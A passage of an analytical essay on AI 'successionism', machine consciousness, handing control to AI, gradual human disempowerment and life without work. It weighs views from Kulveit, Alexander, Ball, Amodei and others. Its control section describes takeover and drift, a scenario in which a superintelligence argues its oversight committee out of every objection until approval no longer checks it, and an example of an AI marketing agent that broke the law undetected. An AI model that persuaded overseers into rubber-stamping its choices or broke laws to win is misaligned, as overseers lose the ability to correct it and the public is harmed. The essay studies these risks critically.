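The AI researcher Nina Panickssery makes a similar argument. She accepts that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not want smarter and kinder people to replace her family. She does not object to very gradual change in which each generation grows out of the last and approves of the next.

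One reply is that an inborn urge is not a justification, because people also have inborn urges they should resist, such as the urge to hurt their opponents. But a preference has a better claim to respect if it survives careful thought. People often decide to resist a desire for revenge after thinking it through, but such reflection rarely leads them to stop loving their families.

A harder problem is that racists have also appealed to loyalty, sometimes sincerely. Alexander points out that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. His example suggests that loyalty can justify refusing to make way for others, but not taking what they are entitled to. A mother may spend her savings on her own child instead of a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's kidney. By the same standard, people may decline to be replaced, however impressive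 the machines are, but loyalty to other humans does not justify mistreating conscious machines.

Williams goes too far if he means his question to end the discussion. A commander could ask the same question of a soldier in an unjust war, and the soldier would be right to ask what the war was for.

### Minds that may not be conscious

Shiller assumes that the successors will be conscious. Alexander thinks consciousness could disappear from the universe if only a few kinds of information processing produce it, and he says this would perhaps be a total loss. The next table uses the same numbers as before, with 100 units of resources, and with well-being set to zero for unconscious machines.

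| Who gets the resources | Total if machines are conscious | Total if they are not | Expected total at a 30% chance of consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half each | 300 | 50 | 125 |
| Machines only | 500 | 0 | 150 |

Someone who cares only about expected total value should choose replacement as soon as the chance that the machines are conscious exceeds 20%. But at 30%, replacement has a 70% chance of leaving a world with nothing of value in it, and nobody in that world would notice the mistake. Sharing and waiting both avoid this risk. A century spent studying consciousness would take up 0.01% of a million-year future.

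*Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) discusses a test that looks for signs of consciousness in how a machine handles ideas such as reincarnation or leaving one's body. The paper notes that advanced language models could easily pass it. This is unsurprising, since the models have learned from what conscious people have written about these ideas.

Alexander would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Millions of copies of one model working together might be closer to a single mind than to a nation. This complicates any attempt to add up happiness, because it is unclear whether a million copies having exactly the same pleasant experience would count as a million good lives or one.

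Uncertainty about machine consciousness affects both sides of the argument, because people who wrongly assume machines aren't conscious could make them suffer on a huge scale. That risk is a reason to be careful about creating such machines and how we treat them, but it doesn't make replacing people safer.

### What competition selects for

According to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted to let the best minds win. But the traits that help a mind win may not be good ones. In Hendrycks's example, a marketing agent that broke the law without being caught outcompeted a more honest one.

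Some valuable traits would probably survive competition. Alexander notes that a machine with almost any goal has reason to study physics. Music might not survive, because it seems to be a by-product of how human brains developed, and a system optimised only for one goal might have no use for it. He describes a hopeful future, in which robots settle the galaxy with their own art, monuments and political quarrels, and a terrible one, in which an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. He expects the default outcome to be somewhere in between.

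A successionist could reply that evolution produced love and music without aiming at either, so competition between machines might do the same. It might, but the conditions would be different. Alexander suggests that art may have begun partly as a way to impress others. If so, it depended on individuals who could not look inside each other's minds, and machines that can inspect and copy one another may never need to impress anyone.

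Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement to build AI as fast as possible, claims that the universe favours matter that captures and uses more energy, and he wants to help this process along. Even if he is right about the physics, using more energy does not make a thing good, as the kettle in Chaisson's measure shows. A comment on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* adds that successionists need not maximise any single quantity. Someone might just come to know a particular AI and find it more compassionate than most people.

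Kulveit accuses successionists of defending a modest claim, that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, but acting on a much bolder one, that whatever succession happens by default will be good. The two claims have opposite practical implications, since a person who wants a successor with Faggella's traits has a strong reason to slow down and find out how to produce them. Alexander thinks that creating a successor we could be proud of requires the same work as being able to trust an AI with decisions about humanity's future.

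### Successors as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça consider a case in which humans will die out anyway, because of runaway climate change or an incurable virus. In that case, human claims and loyalties give no reason to prefer a world without machines, and the only question left is whether a world with successors would be better than an empty one.

Lavazza and Vilaça propose humanoid robots that learn a person's memories, character and tastes by observation, as the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* does when it prepares to take the place of a dying girl. Although the robots would probably not be conscious, Lavazza and Vilaça believe they would preserve part of what makes human life valuable, because they could add to knowledge and behave well towards each other. The robots might even restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards conscious beings like us.

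Factories could hardly build billions of such robots, so somebody would have to choose whom to copy and which traits to keep. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that humanity could agree on this in an emergency, so they would leave the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, perhaps after a democratic vote to do so. But an algorithm learns from examples or goals that people give it. If the designers tell it to favour non-violence, they have already made part of the choice, and people would then disagree about what the designers should tell it.

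In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler replies to a proposal to create AI successors to humanity. He worries that its proponents accept extinction too readily, when the same effort could go into preventing it. A rogue superintelligence could also interfere with the successors, and a network of friendly AIs strong enough to stop it could presumably save humanity as well.

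How to divide effort between preventing extinction and preparing successors depends on the odds. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1%, and successors would have a 50% chance of working and would preserve 20% of what we value if they did. Preparing them is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1% of that value, the same as cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9%. If the same money could reduce the risk by more than that, it should go to prevention first.

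The 20% figure may be far too high. Erler imagines living extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, writing great novels or playing superb chess without being aware of anything. He thinks few of us would want those years, even to finish work that death would otherwise interrupt. If such a life has little value for the person living it, a planet full of such lives may have little value either. He suggests that the proposal would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

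Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) answer that the successors would still be worth creating in case humans die out, but unlike Shiller, they do not want anyone to create them in order to hasten our extinction. Even if Erler is wrong and unconscious successors would be better than nothing, that would not make them better than us.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit focuses more on why people adopt successionism than on whether it is true. He starts with the discomfort of working on AI. Almost everyone wants to think of themselves as good, yet many developers are speeding up AI despite knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic. They may also feel sad that machines will make human achievements seem less important, and fear ending up on the losing side of history.

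Successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir, relieves several worries about AI. If it is true, the people building AI are heroes, the end of human importance is a kind of progress, and there is no catastrophe to fear. Kulveit compares the spread of ideas to evolution. People recombine old ideas, such as guilt about how humans treat animals or the image of AIs as children, and the combinations that ease the most distress tend to catch on. He expects the pressure toward comforting ideas to be strongest among people close to AI development. He hopes that those who know about this pressure will be more suspicious of ideas that make them feel heroic.

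This explanation does not show that successionism is false. A nervous passenger may believe that flying is safe because the thought is comforting, and the belief is still true. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he gives his reasons in an appendix. One commenter thought it was bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said that someone could write a similar post about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom.

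The origin of a belief does affect how strongly its popularity counts as evidence. If successionism would spread among AI developers whether or not it was true, then the number of developers who believe it is almost no evidence of its truth. The same would apply to a room full of people applauding Faggella, and equally to people who reject successionism because they find it comforting to think that nothing could be better than us.

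Kulveit offers a mechanism and quotations, but no measurements. A survey could test his explanation by comparing people who build AI with people who know as much about it but do something else for a living. If he is right, the builders should find successionism more attractive, and those who worry most about the dangers of their own work should find it most attractive.

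## Keeping, sharing or handing over control

A person can reject successionism and still want AI systems to run the government because they think people would be better off. The risk depends on what people give up and whether they can get it back. A hospital delegates a task when it lets an AI system read routine scans. It hands over the whole institution if its board makes the system the director, with power over budgets, staff and treatment. The board can also lose its influence by drift, without anyone deciding to give it up, if every department relies on the system a little more each year until the board approves whatever the system proposes. In a takeover, the system locks the administrators out against their will.

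| Case | Does anyone decide to give up control? | How people could get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Yes, over one task | Give the task to someone else |
| Handover | Yes, over an institution | Dismiss the system, if it still accepts dismissal |
| Drift | No, many small decisions add up | Rebuild skills and rules in many places at once |
| Takeover | No, the system seizes control | Defeat the system |

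Handover can happen at several levels. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a LessWrong post, lists handovers by an AI company that lets its systems decide on research and safety, by a government, by a coalition of governments, and by humanity as a whole. A commenter adds that people can take decisions back only if they have stayed competent to make them, and that paying to maintain this competence looks most wasteful when the AI is performing well. The doctors whose unaided detection rate fell after AI became routine are a small example of losing such competence.

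In *Types of handoff to AIs*, a draft published for comment, the forecasting group AI Futures Project draws another distinction, between handing off trust and handing off decisions. People hand off trust when a system could do them great harm if it chose to. They hand off decisions when a system decides by itself, or when a human approves whatever it recommends. A hospital that lets AI control its patients' treatment does both. But a system can deserve trust and still be the wrong one to decide, as an honest and obedient chief executive may take a charity in a direction its board never wanted.

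In the group's scenario for 2028, an oversight committee has formal authority over a superintelligence that negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee used to object to the system's proposals, but each time the system argued that the objection was wrong, and the members eventually agreed and stopped objecting. They may have been wrong every time, but they can no longer tell whether the system is right or only persuasive, so their approval is no longer a check on it.

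### Restraint, shared authority or release

People who expect rivalry usually recommend against building systems that could compete with humans for power. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team and used to advise the White House on AI, called in September 2026 for an end to the AI "race". According to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that experts can no longer guarantee, or soon won't be able to, that the most advanced systems will not do dangerous and unpredictable things. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a moratorium on new data centres until the United States has strong safeguards.

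Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) opposes the moratorium because it would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage. Ball asks whether he should envy another country for sooner building machines that it can't control either. The disagreement depends on whether the first country to build such machines could control them, since otherwise it would gain nothing by winning the race.

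The complementarity account recommends shared authority. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and think this needs neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They are describing a world without superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually presented. For more capable systems, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes that AIs manage urgent risks, including those from building still better AIs, while people keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. The AIs would have to remain corrigible, meaning they would accept correction from people.

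This division is attractive but hard to maintain, because urgent decisions have long-term effects. An AI that prevents a war by designing a permanent treaty has also decided part of how the Earth will be governed.

Successionists recommend release, which means letting machines pursue their own goals. Handover also puts machines in charge, but for people's benefit, so its supporters should want to reverse it if people are worse off under it.

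### How influence can drift away

People could lose control without anyone wanting them to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. People steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, which protects people even when nobody is steering. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money herself because somebody needs her work. US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60% of GDP for over a century.

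If AI does the work, both protections weaken. A strike has no effect on an employer who doesn't need the strikers. People who lose their wages have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what those people want. AI may also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. A company that profits from addictive products could use AI to make them more addictive, and would no longer need staff who might object.

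Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that would push firms in this direction. Like Hendrycks, they expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Finally, people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers makes automation more necessary.

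How quickly control passes to AI depends on how much human oversight slows firms' growth. Suppose firms run entirely by AI have 1% of a market and grow by 20% a year, while supervised firms grow by 10%. The unsupervised firms reach half the market after about 53 years. If they instead grow by 50% a year, they reach it in about 15. A large disadvantage from oversight may therefore give governments only a few election cycles to respond, rather than decades.

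Ball describes the same pressure in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, not the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, invest its capital and make its products. If it outperforms competitors whose staff work with AI, and people only slow it down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. Once this happens throughout the economy, the market may serve what machines want as much as what people want. Ball thinks many people in the technology industry believe, but seldom say aloud, that humans will lose their primacy over the world in some such way, and he calls this belief the "silent consensus".

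This argument is incomplete because an owner who stops interfering may still receive the profits, as someone with a pension fund does now. People lose their power only if they also lose the income or the ability to change the company's course when they dislike it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human control in one area spread to others. People might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of their gains on influencing laws and public opinion, which helps them gain more. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI may give it new ways to shape what they think.

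In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if people's income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share would fall from 60% to 1.2%. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

Absolute disempowerment would obviously be a catastrophe. Whether relative disempowerment would be one depends partly on values, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges, because people disagree about which kinds of influence matter. The paper treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A country that lets AI run its railways but could resume running them itself within a year does not meet that condition.

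*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a smaller version of the problem in real conversations with chatbots and considers how it could contribute to the larger one. A writer who lets a chatbot choose her arguments may publish views she would not have reached alone. If writers who do this outcompete those who don't, more of a society's culture could express values that nobody in particular chose. But evidence from conversations cannot show how far whole economies or governments have drifted.

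### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that drift scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people will interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, possibly before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. He calls an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity".

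This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily", because weakness in one area makes resistance harder in the others. Jedlička's mechanisms do not guarantee a good outcome, since a social conflict can end in a ban, a dictatorship or a faster race.

When people resist probably matters more than whether they do. A general strike today would stop the economy. If machines did 90% of the work and the remaining 10% were essential, a strike could still stop it. Workers might therefore keep their leverage until very late, then lose it quickly once machines could do the last essential tasks. People who began to resist after that would need some means other than refusing to work.

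### Ownership, votes and law without labour

Pensioners and shareholders show that people can have income and influence without working. In a comment on *Types of handoff to AIs*, one reader points out that employees could probably expropriate the shareholders if they all acted together, but shareholders don't worry about this because the incentives against it are strong. Perhaps people could own the machines' companies in the same way.

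Most people own too few shares to live on, so this would require redistribution. Owners who spend their income also fall behind owners who reinvest it. If people's wealth grew by 10% a year and AI systems could own wealth that grew by 20%, people's share of all wealth would fall from 99% to half in 53 years, the same time as for the supervised firms. A law against AI systems owning property would prevent this, but it would also rule out the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose to keep the peace.

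Ownership also depends on police and courts, and these depend on the state. Dean Ball published *These Parchment Barriers* on OpenAI's website in August 2026, under the title *Introducing Intelligence Age*. He argues that states have had to bargain with their people because rulers needed them as soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres supply the revenue, rulers no longer need the bargain, and people could lose power even while they keep voting.

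The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how a ruler's dependence on people limits his power. The coup's leaders ordered an assault on the Russian parliament, but commanders and soldiers refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robot soldiers built to obey would have attacked. Elections have force because the people a usurper needs to carry out his orders might refuse.

Oil states are the closest existing test of what happens when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) predicts that AI will have a similar effect and calls for a tax on AI use before governments lose the incentive to pass one. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens are much richer than most of the world but have very little say in how they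 are governed, so they are a better example of relative disempowerment than of poverty.

Norway, on the other hand, was a democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one. This supports the case for acting early, though Norway is only a partial test because it still needs its people to work. A tax on AI would not restore the state's need for workers, since the revenue would come from data centres. Citizens would therefore also need a claim on the money that politicians could not easily cancel. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Voters have kept the dividend, but the governor cut it by about half in 2016.

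Law alone cannot replace labour power. James Madison gave the reason when he doubted that "parchment barriers" could restrain people with power. Like Madison, Ball would set powers against each other so that no company or small group can dominate. He also wants every high-stakes action by an AI system to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. A country could go further and deliberately remain partly dependent on people, by requiring human officers to approve the use of force or by allowing only humans to serve as judges and police officers. *Liberty by Design Up to Speed Version* warns that automating the military and the executive without stronger checks could give leaders so much power that "we may never be free again".

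A country that followed such rules would have slower forces than a rival that didn't, so the rules would be easier to keep under an international agreement. Someone must also be able to refuse a leader who breaks the rules. Soldiers can do this today, and if machines replace them, perhaps the machines should be able to refuse too.

### The case for handing over

Scott Alexander based a defence of handover on that thought in October 2026. He rejects successionism, but argues that people's own interests might be best served if AIs that truly cared about those interests were in control. He thinks this sounds wrong mainly to people who see the state as the highest expression of a nation. He argues that a liberal sees the state as a service that provides order, coordination and redistribution. He says we would let robots collect rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he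 sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

Comparing legislating to collecting rubbish leaves out part of a legislator's job. Nearly everyone agrees on what it means to collect the rubbish, but legislators also have to decide what the state should aim for and who should pay. An AI might be far better than people at meeting a carbon emissions target without having any better claim to set it.

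Alexander orders his proposals from weakest to strongest, starting with one about the army. Would-be tyrants in democracies need workers and soldiers, who mostly believe in democracy, and AI could replace both. If AI soldiers obeyed the president, he could stage a coup whenever he liked. If they needed joint approval from the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, those few people could divide power among themselves. Requiring 51% of voters to approve every military order would be safer, but Alexander doubts that anyone could make it work. He would therefore make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. He thinks this is much like relying on human soldiers' belief in democracy, but more final.

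He calls the idea "Kemalist AI", after the Turkish army's tradition of guarding the republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded. The main danger is that AI soldiers could do what that army did in 1960 and 1980, when it overthrew elected governments and claimed to be protecting the republic. Soldiers loyal to democracy have to decide what counts as democracy when a court and a parliament disagree, or when an election is close and each side accuses the other of fraud. Whoever trains them could also secretly build in an exception to that loyalty. The proposal would protect a country from an ordinary coup only if several parties that distrust one another could inspect the soldiers' software.

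Alexander next proposes letting an AI stand for president. He imagines an election between four human politicians and one perfectly aligned AI, which cannot lie, has no self-interest, knows when to defer to the public and is closest to your views on policy. He asks whether you would vote for one of the humans instead. He expects people to reject the premise, because in fables such a candidate always turns out to have a fatal flaw. He thinks that reaction is too cynical.

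If voters could be sure of all that, it would be hard to justify choosing a worse president. But they would have to judge the candidate from its own words and from assurances by the company that built it. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment usually followed a chatbot's wrong answers, even on puzzles they could have checked. Elections let people correct a mistake, so an AI president with a fixed term would be much less dangerous than one with no term limit, provided the army obeyed the result when the AI lost.

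A third idea is to give every citizen an AI representative trained on their political views. The AI would vote on laws as the citizen would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate, and she could overrule it at any time. Alexander sees this as a remedy for the weaknesses of direct democracy, such as Californian ballot measures with attractive titles and hidden handouts to interest groups.

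This plan keeps the most authority with people, at least on paper. If few people checked how their representatives voted, it would amount to handing over control. A few companies would probably supply most of the representatives. If one company's model represented 60% of citizens and its slant switched 5% of their votes from one side to the other, 3% of all votes would switch and the margin would change by six percentage points.

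### Human primacy and self-determination

In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, on which *The Silent Consensus* is based, Ball argued that people should keep control of the world because they built its societies. He said that AIs may join the conversation, but that it remains "a human conversation". He calls this attitude "human chauvinism". The quotations come from The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile report in a student magazine.

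People who build something have a claim to it and a good reason to object if someone else takes it, but this does not show that they should never entrust it to others. A founder may appoint an outsider to run the family firm and still own it. Ball's argument is therefore stronger against takeover and drift than against a handover that people choose and can cancel.

The Harvard Salient objects that Ball doesn't say what makes human life valuable beyond its being human. It also reports that he would consider limiting some knowledge of AI to a trusted few, or even nationalising the industry, and complains that this would leave everyone else under the control of a monopoly. Human primacy is compatible with rule by very few humans, but Ball wrote in his August essay that no company or oligopoly should control the basic structure of society, so his remedy could conflict with his own principles.

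Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objects on grounds of legitimacy, which covers that case too. In a post reprinted by NDTV Profit, he writes that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but holds that even if it is true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He writes that the argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

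This argument works well against an AI that takes power because it is competent. It is less decisive against Alexander's AI president, who would have won an election. Amodei could reply that people can also vote for a dictator, and that a vote no longer counts as self-determination if it ends all later votes. On that view, the important question is whether people can reverse a handover.

In a New York Times column, Ezra Klein presents a thought experiment about an irreversible loss of power. Americans can press a red button that makes China permanently far more powerful than the United States, and in return they get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever. He asks whether they would press it, then puts AI in China's place. Many people would refuse, which suggests that they value control for more than the comfort it brings. Alexander could answer that the example relies on the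 national pride he wants to set aside. A cleaner version would offer the same wealth in return for permanent rule by a kind and competent foreign government that nobody had reason to resent. People who still refused would be objecting to the permanence or to the loss of self-rule.

### Whether a stable alternative exists

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz dislikes handover, but the only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI at all. He thinks the other alternatives are worse or would not last long. He says most AI companies have no plan. He argues that they know handover is unpopular and probably unwise, so they talk about democracy and hope that wiser AIs will help them think of something.

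The drift argument explains why he expects other plans to be unstable. Suppose ten countries have superintelligent systems and all promise to let people make the important decisions. Any of them could gain an advantage by letting its systems make more of them, and the other nine would have trouble telling whether its ministers had made a decision or only signed it.

As an alternative, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Well-behaved systems would have to stay far enough ahead of badly behaved ones to keep them from endangering the world. Barak thinks the present path does not lead there. Mowshowitz replies that even the better path would require limiting the pace of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a limit.

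An agreement not to build superintelligence has a similar problem with cheating, but inspectors could check it more easily. They can count advanced chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, whereas no instrument measures whether a human decision is real. This is probably the best argument for Mowshowitz's conclusion, though a ban becomes harder to enforce as training needs fewer chips. It doesn't prove him right, because he has shown only that nobody has yet offered a plan that satisfies him. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

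### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that leading AI executives were pushing back against a view that, according to its unnamed sources, was common inside Anthropic. Other outlets' summaries of the view differed. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that some employees believe humanity may eventually need to hand over certain decisions. NDTV Profit describes the view as being that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that people will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. The first summary describes a prediction about what may become necessary and the last a recommendation, so readers could form very different ideas of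 what Anthropic's staff think depending on which one they read.

Among Anthropic's rivals, Sam Altman had said earlier that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and called it important to advocate for this. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to NDTV Profit, the critics had not named Anthropic, though many people reportedly took their remarks to be about Amodei's outlook. Ball told Axios that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles and that only some of the people who hold it think it is good. He was describing those circles in general, so his remark does not confirm what the sources said about Anthropic.

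Amodei replied on X the same day. He wrote that he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, that it was absurd to suggest he did, and that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea". He pointed to his essays, including one that warns against AI companies seizing power. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has repeatedly advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

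These replies make clear what Amodei says he believes, and his published essays support him. But he and the spokesperson spoke only about his views and Claude's training, so the claim about his employees' beliefs remains unsettled. On the published evidence, it rests on unnamed sources.

Amodei also complained that critics confuse governing the world with automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks will save many lives, but he would slow or stop some uses to give workers time to adapt. He repeated that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision. He denied that other companies behave differently and accused some of their leaders of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

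Autonomous weapons are a difficult case for his distinction because they perform a task and also exercise the state's power over life and death. Amodei had written that such weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy. In his post he replied that he had risked the company's future by refusing to let the military use its existing models for them. Reason reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain threat" after the company demanded a promise not to use its technology for autonomous killing or domestic mass surveillance, and that Anthropic sued.

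The drift argument raises a deeper problem for Amodei. He writes that no single decision-maker should settle how far automation goes, and that governments, companies and consumers will each decide some cases. This is sensible for any one case. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that thousands of these reasonable decisions about tasks could leave people unable to govern, even though nobody voted to hand over government. To rule that out, Amodei would need a way to measure the total effect of those decisions, and someone with the authority to act on it.

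### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that most Americans do not want companies to build superintelligence as fast as they can. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building it under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 US adults. Of these, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported the current fast and unregulated development. The 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI if it met those conditions, so the survey does not show that most people want it never to be built. But people who insist on controllable AI would presumably object to a handover that people could not reverse.

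Support for AI in government varies widely between countries. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they felt about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI system with access to people's data. Among European respondents, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents were against the idea, as were 60% of Americans. In China, 75% supported it. The survey took place before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable AI system, and some supporters may have been more annoyed with politicians than confident in machines. The proposal would also have given AI only some of the seats in a parliament that people still elected, so it was closer to sharing authority than to handing it over.

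## What people would live for

People could keep control of their governments and still lose the purpose that work gives them. Besides an income, a radiologist's job gives her patients who need her, mastery of something difficult, standing among her neighbours, a timetable and the company of colleagues. If a machine read every scan, a pension could replace her income but not the rest.

Many people already get some of these things without a job. A retired electrician has an income but no set schedule, and a stay-at-home father has children who need him, though he earns no wage. What people would lose, and what role they would have left, depends on which of the three accounts proves right.

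| Account | What people are most likely to lose | Role left for them | Difficulty with the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Income and standing, as machines take over paid tasks | Guardian, who stops machines from taking what people need | Few people may have the skill |
| Complementarity | Mastery, if they stop practising what machines do for them | Partner | It lasts only while people add something |
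| Succession | The knowledge that others need them | Ancestor, who made the machines, or dependant, whom the machines support | Neither has to do anything |

Guarding machines could be vital work, but inspecting systems that hardly ever fail would be dull. Partnership can preserve all six benefits or spoil several of them. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI, warns that current systems often force workers to keep up with machines, and can reduce their skills, put them under surveillance and confine them to repetitive tasks. An ancestor can be proud of the machines, as parents are of grown-up children, but would still need something to do each day. A dependant may live as comfortably as a rich family's child, but may also have as little say in decisions unless people still govern themselves.

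### Life without a job

The best-known study of what people lose along with their jobs comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published it in 1933. Their team spent the winter of 1931–32 in the village, where nobody had a job in about three-quarters of the 478 families. The researchers interviewed villagers, collected diaries of how they spent their time and checked the library's records. The villagers borrowed only about half as many books as in 1929, although they had more time to read and the library had stopped charging. When the researchers watched people walk down the main street, nearly two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with about a sixth of the women, who still had housework to do.

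Jahoda later argued that a job has one obvious function, earning a living, and five hidden ones. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside their family, ties them to goals larger than their own, gives them status and identity, and forces them to be active. If she is right, money alone will not make up for losing a job.

But the people of Marienthal were also desperately poor. When a cat or dog disappeared, its owner assumed that somebody had eaten it. The villagers had not chosen their free time, and a family could lose its benefit if one of them earned a little on the side. Unemployed people today often feel ashamed, and their friends are at work all day. If machines did nearly everything and everyone had a good income, there would be no shame in not working, and friends would be free to do things together during the day, such as rehearsing in a choir.

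In a German study published in 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb separated the effect of shame from that of idleness by following long-term unemployed people into retirement. These people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, even though they had not been working before. Much of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what society expects. If nobody worked, that expectation would disappear, but people could also lack a comfort that pensioners have, the memory of having been useful.

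Some people may need only a little work. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) used surveys that followed 71,113 working-age people in the UK between 2009 and 2018. When people moved from having no paid work to working eight hours a week or less, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average, after allowing for household income and other differences. Longer hours brought no further improvement. Life satisfaction followed a similar pattern for men, but women needed about 20 hours a week for a comparable gain.

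If machines took over three-quarters of the work of people who now work 36 hours a week, and those people shared the rest equally, each would work nine hours, enough for the mental health benefit. But the people in the study had jobs that an employer needed someone to do. We can't infer from the result whether eight hours would help as much if everyone knew that a machine could do the job better.

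OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran a large American trial of cash payments. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. According to results published in 2024, those who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. Their leisure time increased more than their time on any other activity. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both effects had faded by the second.

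The fading fits Jahoda's view that people need more than money, though the recipients may have just got used to the payments. Most still had to work, because $12,000 a year is too little to live on and they knew when the payments would stop. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effects of extra money than about life without needing a job.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in progressive countries would be four to eight times as rich. They would no longer have to struggle for subsistence and would face their "permanent problem" of how to live well with so much leisure. He dreaded the change because evolution and habit had trained people to strive and not to enjoy. He expected them to share the remaining work and thought three hours a day would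 satisfy most people's need to work.

Keynes predicted the growth in wealth well, but he expected working hours to fall much further than they have. In Greenberg's podcast *The path to utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom estimates that people work perhaps 25% less than when Keynes made the prediction. They took most of the gains as higher consumption, partly to keep up with their neighbours. Keynes had noticed that the desire to be superior to others may have no limit, but he underestimated its effect. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* adds that the well-off took most of the gains in productivity after the 1980s, and people whose pay hardly rises cannot afford to cut their hours.

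These objections count against Keynes's timetable more than against his worry. In Bostrom's example, two billionaires each want the world's largest yacht, and no amount of growth can satisfy both. But if machines do every job better and more cheaply, nobody can earn a bigger yacht by working, so even people who would have kept working out of greed will have leisure.

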